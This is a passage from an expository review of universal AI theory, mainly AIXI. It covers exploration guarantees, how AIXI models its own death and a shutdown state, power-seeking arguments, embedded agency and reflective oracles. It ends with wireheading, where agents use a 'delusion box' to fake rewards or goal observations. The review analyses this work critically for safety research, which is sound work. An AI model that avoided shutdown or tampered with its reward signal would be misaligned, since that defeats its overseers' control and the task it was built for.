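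Bauwens and colleagues review other proposals made since 1965 and find no solution. One proposal is a stricter definition of universality, but for ordinary program length it allows exactly the same complexity functions. Leonid Levin, Gregory Chaitin and John Tromp each designed specific machines, and Tromp's universal program is only 425 bits long. Other researchers have made almost no use of Levin's and Chaitin's machines. Bauwens and colleagues also show how to modify a machine so that each of a hundred chosen operations adds at most 10 bits to the length of a description, which lets designers adjust what counts as simple to suit their purposes.

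The objection that the priors are contrived works well against the claim that AIXI might follow any policy, since each of those priors has a particular policy built into it. It works less well against the claim that the choice of universal machine can determine whether AIXI ever tries some action. In the earlier example with two levers, making the program for the generous environment 2 bits longer was enough to stop the agent from trying lever B, and program lengths can differ by much more than that between reasonable languages.

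Another proposal in the discussion was to start with a supervised learning phase, in which an operator would override the agent's controls and make it try various outputs so that it learned it was not in Hell. This would work well against the dogmatic prior described above, because ν predicts a reward of 0 after any deviation, so a single positive reward would refute it. But one could also construct an environment that penalizes deviations only after training, and the training phase would provide no evidence against it.

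A critic of the proposal gave an example that doesn't depend on timing. In it, the prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun. No operator would let the agent test that during training. The critic concluded that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior and may not be enough with a bad one. The proposal's defender still thought a learning phase was necessary, because a real system could only approximate the correct prior at first.

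### Agents that keep exploring

An alternative is to change the agent so that its eventual behaviour depends less on the prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, formalized this goal by comparing an agent's expected value from its current position with the best value achievable from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over time does so. Their proof that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal covers only deterministic agents, which never choose at random.

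*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that does use chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real until the remaining rewards count for little, then draws again. In Armstrong's example, it would draw Heaven about once in 21 draws, output a 1 and discover the truth. AIXI would never do so, because it always acts on the average over both environments.

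The true environment never loses all its weight, so a Thompson sampler keeps acting on it from time to time. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers, whatever positive weights it starts with, so this conclusion passes the encoding test. The agent doesn't meet the strong standard, because it may never stop trying experiments that reduce its reward, though it tries them less and less often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which does meet the standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

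All these agents maintain a model of their environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a similar result for AIQI, an agent without one. AIQI directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Eventually it stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable value. For a margin of 0.1, with each reward counting for 90 percent as much as the one before, the proof requires the probability of acting at random to be at most 1 in 1,000 per cycle.

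The result requires AIQI to consider the correct hypothesis about its future rewards, which depend on its own behavior. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a randomized oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it. They also show that adding the same random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, makes it nearly optimal in the long run.

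Designers often encourage exploration by rewarding curiosity, but that can fail even when the agent maximizes the reward perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent can't predict, or never. At the start, the agent can either play with a display that shows random digits and colours, or leave the display off and inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Agents rewarded for rare or surprising observations choose the display, even though they already know the rule that generates its output.

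Viteri and colleagues propose a standard for exploration that needs no prior. One policy explores at least as well as another if its records can be used to imitate the other's as accurately as desired in every possible world. An agent that inspected the machine can imitate the display by generating random digits, but an agent that played with the display can't work out the answer it missed, because an alarm that has been silent so far may still sound later.

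None of the asymptotic guarantees specifies how long the agent will take. Leike and colleagues give an example with 1,001 levers, one of which is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Among the others, one unknown lever gives 1 and the rest give nothing. If the known lever gives 0.99, an agent that always pulls it gets 10 fewer units of reward over 1,000 pulls than an agent that knows the best lever. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it gets about 500 fewer.

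### The cost of trying everything

An agent can make permanent mistakes, such as entering a trap where every action gives a reward of 0. Asymptotic optimality gives the agent no reason to avoid such mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, and once the agent is in the trap, every action is optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times and then gives up on it. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives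 the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it can't stop after n attempts.

If one of those courses of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run it is certain to be destroyed unless it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The exact wording of these theorems does not cover AIQI, but AIQI acts at random at a fixed rate, so it too will eventually perform any finite sequence of actions.

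AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to that date never coming, and it weights each cycle's reward at 90 percent of the previous cycle's. Trying the risky action in the first cycle raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although the agent may miss a permanent reward of 1.

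They propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to defer. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor not doing anything disastrous.

An AIXI-like agent with a broad prior can never rule out that an event it has not yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. The same caution makes the dogmatic prior so restrictive, but *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats it as a safety feature and leaves exploration to a mentor, who takes over for a shrinking share of the agent's time. The bound on the agent's performance depends on the prior weight of the true environment, so the choice of universal machine still affects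 how much reward the agent is guaranteed.

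## Whether AIXI avoids its own death

The semimeasure loss in AIXI's predictions comes from programs that get stuck before producing the next percept. If only two equally likely programs are left and one enters an endless loop in cycle 4, half the probability for that cycle is missing. No algorithm can find and remove all the programs that get stuck, because it would have to solve Turing's halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a predictor that leaves these programs out. This predictor is well defined, but no computer can approximate it, even by improving its guesses forever.

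In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability, the semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in each cycle. A policy chooses an action only after a percept arrives, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again, which they call death.

Death can also be modelled as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, in that every policy has the same value under both. For any environment μ with missing probability, they build a second environment μ′ by adding a death percept that has exactly the missing probability, repeats forever once it appears, and carries a reward of 0. The values match because the death percept adds only zeros to the sum. An agent with missing probability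 therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 in every cycle, even though its definition doesn't specify that reward.

Two theorems follow from the fact that an action causing certain, immediate death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If every reward is negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent kills itself as soon as it can.

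These theorems don't show that AIXI preserves itself, because they are about AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment from the start. AIXI is never certain that an action is fatal, because its mixture always includes some environment in which the next percept arrives. Even AIμ will accept death in exchange for enough reward. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment ends in the next cycle, while the other gives a tiny reward once and then nothing forever. An agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the first action.

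Under Hutter's earlier formula for value, the agent in this example gives up almost all of its reward to stay alive. It does so only because of how the formula takes a limit, which counts rewards only in histories that never end and so ignores the reward from the first action. When no probability is missing, the formula agrees with the newer one, which Martin and colleagues use.

### Growing confidence in survival

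AIXI's beliefs about death change as it survives. Suppose μ kills the agent with probability 10 percent in each cycle, and let μ_norm be the same environment with its probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, so that the agent never dies. μ assigns each percept 90 percent of the probability that μ_norm assigns it, so each cycle the agent survives reduces the weight of μ relative to μ_norm by 10 percent. If the two start with equal weight, μ_norm is about 194 times as probable as μ after 50 cycles. An agent that considers only these two environments then estimates its risk of dying in the next cycle at about 0.05 percent, while the true risk is still 10 percent.

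Martin and colleagues prove that the ratio never moves the other way, because the only event that could favour μ is the agent's death, after which it learns nothing. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death, for the actions it takes, goes to zero in the long run whatever the true risk. The long run hardly matters in this example, since the agent has only a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50 cycles. The result about the ratio applies from the first cycle, and it does not depend on the universal machine or the zero point of reward.

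The agent's confidence is more reasonable than it sounds. If dangerous and safe worlds really were equally common, 99.5 percent of the agents still alive after 50 cycles would be in safe ones. The agent also becomes confident only about the actions it takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about whether the fall would kill it, just as an agent with the dogmatic prior never learns what would happen if it disobeyed.

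### Subtracting a constant from every reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 probability of ending before the agent receives the reward. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1.

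- Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- An agent that always chooses the risky action is paid in cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent chooses the safe policy. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for the safe action to −2 and for the risky one to −1. The safe policy then has a value of −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one. If the environment could not end, the subtraction would lower the value of both policies by 3 and leave the agent's preference unchanged. Here it lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 but that of the risky one by only 1, because the agent usually dies before it receives most of the penalties.

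The preference reverses well before the rewards become negative. Subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, which makes the risky policy worth about 0.47 and the safe one 0.4. Positive rewards therefore guarantee only that the agent avoids certain death.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range as a safety device. With negative rewards, an agent that might otherwise improve itself to superintelligence would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard. The proposal also works only if the agent keeps valuing death at 0 while all its other rewards are negative.

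### How independent are the two definitions?

In a footnote, Martin and colleagues write that if the two definitions of death had predicted different behaviour, they might have worried that their results were "more reflective of our model choice" than of intelligent agents in general. They take the agreement as a sign that the definitions capture something fundamental about death.

Martin and colleagues built μ′, the environment with the death state, from μ. They copied all of μ's probabilities and set the death reward to 0, the only value that makes the two agree in general. The second-setting test needs an independent setting, and μ′ is not one, so their agreement shows little about whether the result depends on the model.

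The equivalence is still useful because it makes the implicit reward for death explicit. Suppose death gives a reward of d per cycle. In the perilous environment, the risky policy receives its own rewards for an expected 1/3 of the total weight and d for the other 2/3, so it is worth 2/3 + 2d/3. The safe policy is better whenever d is below 1/2. If we subtract 3 from every reward, including the one for death, the risky policy is worth −1/3 − 2 = −7/3, which is less than −2, so the agent still chooses the safe policy. The reversal happened only because we lowered every reward except the one for death.

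### Missing probability as ignorance

It is doubtful that semimeasure loss represents death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper on the perilous environment, Wyeth writes that this interpretation is not sufficiently justified. A program can get stuck for reasons unrelated to danger, and a program that simulates the destruction of the agent's hardware could keep printing blank observations forever.

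Wyeth and Hutter propose that missing probability could instead represent ignorance, meaning that the program has failed to predict what comes next. They borrow the *credal set* from the theory of imprecise probability, a collection of probability distributions that the agent's information does not rule out. Here it contains every complete distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. If half the probability is missing after some history, the set includes every way of spreading that half over the possible continuations.

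The agent still needs a rule for choosing. A cautious one is to judge each policy by its lowest expected value across the credal set. When the total reward f is never negative, this minimum equals the *Choquet integral*:

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

The formula adds up, over all levels b, the probability that ν guarantees to totals of at least b. If no probability is missing, the result is the ordinary expected value. A second term extends the formula to negative totals.

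In the perilous environment, the worst possible continuation is to receive the lowest possible reward, m, forever. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 + 2m/3, which is the earlier formula with m in place of d. The only rewards in the example are 1 and 2, so m is 1 and the risky policy is worth 4/3, which now beats the safe policy by 1/3. After subtracting 3 from every reward, m is −2 and the risky policy is worth −5/3, which still beats the safe policy's −2 by 1/3.

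Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy more than 2/3 here, because 0 is not a possible reward. They do not discuss shifting the rewards, but the effect of a shift follows from their definition. With weights that sum to 1, adding a constant to every reward, including the lowest, raises every possible total by that constant. The Choquet integral of every policy then rises by the same amount, so no preference can change.

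The table compares this with other treatments. In every row, the safe policy is worth 1 before the subtraction and −2 after it. The last row uses Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the remaining predictions to sum to 1 and so ignores the chance that the environment ends.

| Treatment of missing probability | Risky policy at first | Risky policy after subtracting 3 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
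| Death, worth 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | Safe, then risky |
| Worst case, rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | −5/3 | Risky both times |
| Worst case, with 0 also possible at first | 2/3 | −7/3 | Safe both times |
| Normalization | 2 | −1 | Risky both times |

Only the death reading depends on the zero point, but the worst-case reading depends on another seemingly minor choice, the list of possible rewards. Adding 0 to the list makes the agent choose the safer action, even though neither action ever gives a reward of 0. Standard AIXI has rewards between 0 and 1, so its lowest possible reward is 0 and the worst-case reading gives the same values as the death reading.

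*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses this dependence on purpose. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers let it consider rewards as low as −L, where L is large. One version assigns −L wherever a prediction is missing, which is a case of the Choquet integral. In the perilous environment, a lowest reward of −10 would reduce the risky policy's value to −6.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst, so the worst-case rule is an extra assumption. The choices of an agent that normalizes its predictions don't depend on the zero point either, but that agent always takes the risk.

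### Shutdown in other models

The zero point also causes problems in ordinary reinforcement learning, where no probability is missing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that when tasks can vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change whether finishing is optimal. One solution is to add a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) cautions that this is an assumption about what people value. If finishing one task frees the agent to earn reward on another, the time afterwards is worth more than 0.

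Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, derive shutdown avoidance in a model with finitely many states. They suppose that training gives the agent a goal chosen at random from all those consistent with its training rewards. They then put the agent in an entirely new situation where it can shut down. If there are n other states that it could revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards for the other states repeatedly.

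The proof assumes that no reward is negative, so it is not the independent support it appears to be. Like the death reading, the model counts everything after shutdown as 0. Suppose each cycle counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so that staying in one state forever is worth ten times that state's reward, while the reward for shutdown counts only once. If the two rewards are 1 and 2, in either order, the agent stays on. If both rewards are 3 lower, it shuts down in either case.

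*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) avoids this problem by giving the shutdown state its own reward in every cycle, so adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change which policy is optimal. It argues by counting options. For example, a patient agent might be able to either shut down or enter a room with two places to stay. If three different rewards are assigned to these three states at random, shutdown gets the highest one only a third of the time, so survival is optimal under most reward functions.

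Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this result depends on how many states represent shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With ten such states and the same room, the highest of twelve rewards lies in Dreamland five times out of six, so most reward functions now favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting method that produced the original result.

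AIXI's switch from self-preservation to suicide when its rewards become negative therefore results from the modeling choice to value death at a fixed 0. In all these models, an agent that maximizes expected value still avoids a risk of death when its expected loss from dying exceeds its expected gain from taking the risk. This follows almost directly from the definition of maximizing expected value, and it does not establish that most agents would resist being shut down. Whether a particular agent would resist depends on how much value it expects to lose, which none of these theorems can determine.

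## What changes when AIXI is part of the world it models

AIXI is modeled as separate from the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can damage or alter it. Critics object that a real machine's hardware is part of the world and can be heated, rewritten or crushed. In their standard illustration, a robot running something like AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI could predict what the anvil would do to the computer, but none of its hypotheses represents the computer as the source of its choices.

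The complaint combines two facts about AIXI's definition. First, every hypothesis takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts, so AIXI plans as if it will always be free to choose the best action later. Second, AIXI is not computable, so no world it considers can contain an exact copy of it. A change to the definition can fix one problem without fixing the other.

### Failures that depend on the wiring

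Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda, made the complaint precise with a game for two robots. Rob carries goods worth $1 and Omega carries goods worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's computer show that Rob has committed to handing over its goods. A short hand-written program gets Omega's goods. But if Rob runs AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, and AIXItl's actions go only to the register that drives Rob's motors, AIXItl can't write the commitment into the other registers. It therefore never gets the trade, however much training or computing power it has.

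If AIXItl's actions were connected to all the registers, it could write the commitment, but its first action would replace its own program, very probably with something useless. A reader of Soares's essay suggested another arrangement, in which the computer stores a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl writes, and then restores the backup. Writing a program then becomes an ordinary action whose results AIXItl can learn, and it could make the commitment if the backup were stored where Omega doesn't look. AIXItl does fail under the first arrangement, but AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to connect the agent to a computer.

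Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a similar reply to another of Soares's examples. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. Breaking a code would release all ten, but the computing this takes produces so much heat that the box detects it and destroys the prizes. Soares argues that AIXI can't conceive of heating up by thinking. Wyeth answers that an approximation of AIXI will learn the effects of long computations if it controls which computations run on its hardware.

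AIXI faces a harder case when the world changes its actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning an ordinary room earns 0.5 and cleaning an irradiated room earns 1. But radiation there turns "clean" into "smash" four times out of five, and smashing earns nothing, so going in earns only 0.2 on average.

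What the robot learns depends on whether its records list the actions its body performed or the actions it chose. Records of performed actions show that cleaning the irradiated room always earned a reward of 1, so AIXI goes back in, planning to clean this time. Records of chosen actions show that choosing "clean" in that room earned that reward only a fifth of the time, so AIXI stays out. Hardened AIXI, a variant Wyeth developed with Hutter, recalculates at every step what it would have chosen and uses that as its record. It treats the radiation as a fault in the world, much as a player might treat a sticky button.

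AIXI's definition doesn't distinguish the two kinds of record, because they are identical when nothing interferes with the agent. The conclusion that the robot fails to learn about radiation therefore doesn't pass the encoding test. The same applies to the anvil. If engineers let a hardened agent see that harmless tampering with its hardware changes its actions, it could infer that an anvil would change them permanently. It could then avoid the anvil without believing that the computer produces its choices.

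### One distribution for actions and percepts

A more direct way to make the agent part of the world it models is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result *joint AIXI* in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its hypotheses are programs that print the entire history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and shorter programs again start with more weight. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and predicts the next percept. A program therefore gains weight for predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

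Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The worry is that joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform. The true history then comes from outside the set of hypotheses, so the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions become accurate doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

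Their example is a world that copies the agent, so each percept is the action just taken, 0 or 1. Using a 2011 theorem about predicting selected bits, they show that for some sequence of actions, the probability of the correct next percept never settles at 1. They conclude that the product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole sequence of correct percepts, goes to 0. For example, if 50 predictions each give the correct percept a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.005.

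Ordinary AIXI can't predict this badly. If the program for the copying world is 10 bits long, that world has 1/1,024 of the prior weight, and the product of the probabilities AIXI gives the correct percepts can never fall below 1/1,024. So at most 65 predictions can give the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less.

The failure disappears if joint AIXI normalizes its predictions. Like AIXI's mixture, the joint distribution has semimeasure loss, so its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. Suppose it gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.03. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 raises the first to about 0.95. Wyeth and Hutter show that, after normalization, the probability of the correct next percept goes to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

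Together, the two theorems show that the predictor in the copying world learns that percepts copy actions. Of the probability it assigns to some percept coming, the share on the wrong percept shrinks to zero. Its error is that it keeps returning to a substantial probability that no percept will come at all.

The failure also requires the agent to count its own actions as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant that uses the same programs but updates their weights only on percepts. Its predictions are at least as good as those of AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor, so it learns the copying world without normalization.

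The negative theorem proves only that a harmful sequence of actions exists, and that sequence is not computable. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to act well. The positive theorem gives no rate of learning. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments involving chance, but leave the question open.

### Reflective oracles

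None of these changes puts the agent itself among its hypotheses. Simply adding it doesn't work, because the extra hypothesis changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its best action, and the agent is then no longer the one that was added. In game theory, the *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the other player is using is also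 of this kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

A *reflective oracle* solves the problem for a much larger set, which includes every computable strategy. A program T can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. The given program can consult the same oracle, and can even be T itself.

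This might seem to allow a paradox. Suppose T queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, T never outputs 1, so the answer should have been no.
- If the oracle always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
- If the oracle answers yes 60 percent of the time, T outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle should have answered no every time.
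- If the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (value of A − value of B)/2, then asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so the answer is yes and the agent takes A. This makes the agent a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs it has beliefs about.

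If actions A and B are worth the same, the oracle determines how often the agent takes each. AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to break ties, but tie-breaking matters in games like matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both must randomize, but an agent that maximizes expected value has no reason to randomize unless its two options have exactly the same expected value. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that the oracle can make these values equal because it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never answer, which gives it enough influence over the agents' beliefs.

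In 2001 Foster and Young proved that such players almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other if the payoffs are shifted by small random real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued shifts. They are right, but their reply shows that the result depends on exact ties.

Exact ties also make the result of the limit test depend on what one approximates. Leike and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approximate some reflective oracle more and more closely, although it cannot compute how close it is. Suppose the true answer in matching pennies is a fair coin flip and the approximation is off by 0.001. An agent that follows the approximate oracle shows heads 49.9 or 50.1 percent of the time, so its behaviour approaches the ideal as the error shrinks, and the limit is regular. The limit is singular for an agent that estimates the two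 values itself and picks the larger one, because it shows the same side every time, however small the error.

Leike and colleagues point out that even with the oracle, a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may avoid the actions that would correct its beliefs, as it does with the dogmatic prior. Thompson samplers, by contrast, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Another problem is that there are many reflective oracles, and all the players must share one. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, though they think it reasonable for one agent to use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

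### An agent that predicts itself

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent with one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it chooses the action that looks best if it later acts as it predicts it will, rather than planning all its future actions. As it observes its own choices, it can learn that it tends to choose well.

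Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, provided that its actual policy is among those it considers. They didn't construct a set of policies that includes the agent's own, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. The argument also needs a condition on what the agent predicts about itself in situations it has never entered. Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

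An example from *Unbounded Embedded Agency* shows why the condition matters. An agent on one island would prefer to be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will swim after jumping in, jumping is worth only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

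AIXI would jump because it plans to swim and assumes it will carry out the plan. But the cleaning robot, making the same assumption, goes back into the irradiated room when its records list only what its body did. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that radiation will interfere with them, but it may also distrust itself without good reason.

Wyeth combines one-step choice, the joint distribution and a reflective oracle in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include its own behaviour, which avoids the problem that motivated the adversarial analysis of joint AIXI. The oracle also makes joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor, and Wyeth regards the remaining difference as little more than a choice of starting weights. Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal if it is confident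 enough that it will keep choosing by the same rule. The proof has a gap, and Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Predicting a whole universe

Starting weights matter most when an agent meets others like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a general theory of agents whose hypotheses are *universes*, each describing what the agent does and how everything else responds. Such an agent updates on its actions as well as its percepts, so its choice can be evidence about the rest of the world.

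The paper's example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards the copy's choice as independent of its own always gains 1 by defecting. If it instead thinks the copy will match its choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so it cooperates when m is above 0.75.

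A preference for simple universes encourages beliefs of this kind. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the agent and 50 to describe everything except the agent and its copy. Describing the agent and its environment separately takes 250 bits, because the environment includes the copy. A program for the whole universe can describe the agent once and use the description twice, so it needs only a little over 150. The paper proves that a universal prior over universes always includes some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment.

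Its main results build on this framework:

- If the agent's prior gives some weight to the actual universe, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.
- Sets of hypotheses that meet this condition exist and include all computable universes. The paper constructs them with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can use.
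- Agents of this kind converge approximately to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. These beliefs may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take.

The paper also proves that if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. So to cooperate with its copy, an agent that is part of the world it models must also believe that their choices are correlated and count its own choice as evidence about the copy's.

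Philosophers call choosing this way *evidential decision theory*. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, and should defect. The paper adopts the evidential rule partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible. It also argues that the rule suits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together. That is a reason to model their predictions jointly, but it doesn't show that they choose actions by the evidential rule, so the cooperation result still has to pass the premise test.

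### What remains in dispute

The critics' strongest claim is that AIXI's hypotheses can't include a world containing AIXI. This follows from AIXI's definition, and it means AIXI is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict such a world. It doesn't show that AIXI would predict badly there.

Nobody has proved that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself. No computer can run AIXI, so the prediction must be about some approximation, and it depends on how engineers build, connect and train it. Defenders of AIXI add that people believed for thousands of years in a soul separate from the body and still protected their heads. The comparison shows that people can hold a false theory of the self and still protect themselves, but they also had pain and inherited fears to keep them alive while they learned.

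Demski and Garrabrant object more broadly. They accept that we can learn something from AIXI about agents that update approximately well on an approximately adequate set of hypotheses, but they argue that embedded agents also face problems "different in kind", which a better approximation of AIXI would not solve. They also find major limitations in models based on reflective oracles.

Wyeth, who describes himself as an AIXI enthusiast, now agrees with the critics about limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's unlimited computing power would never need a calculator or a notepad, so the theory of AIXI can't explain how to use one. Reflective AIXI gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter also call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

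Wyeth thinks MIRI's researchers set a very ambitious goal, since a full theory of an efficient embedded agent would come close to a design for superintelligence. He prefers to ask how an agent with unlimited computing power should act inside its world. He admits that this question may have no definite answer, because any agent inside a computationally limited universe must be limited too. One could let the computing power of both the agent and the universe grow without bound, but the result might depend on how fast each grows. For example, the agent might eventually be able to simulate everything around it if its power grows faster than that of the rest of its world, but never if it grows more slowly.

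## Whether an ideal agent tampers with its rewards or its goals

An agent that is part of its world may be able to alter the signal that measures its performance. Researchers call this wireheading. The agent may also be able to rewrite the part of its code that specifies its goals. Either would let it score highly without doing the work its designers wanted.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four variants of AIXI a device called the *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run, and the program can replace any observation with another.

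- A reward-seeking agent makes the box report a reward of 1 in every cycle.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to observe a certain pattern, fakes the pattern. Each cycle of delay halves the value of the goal. If faking takes 3 cycles and real work takes 10, the agent uses the box once it believes there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.
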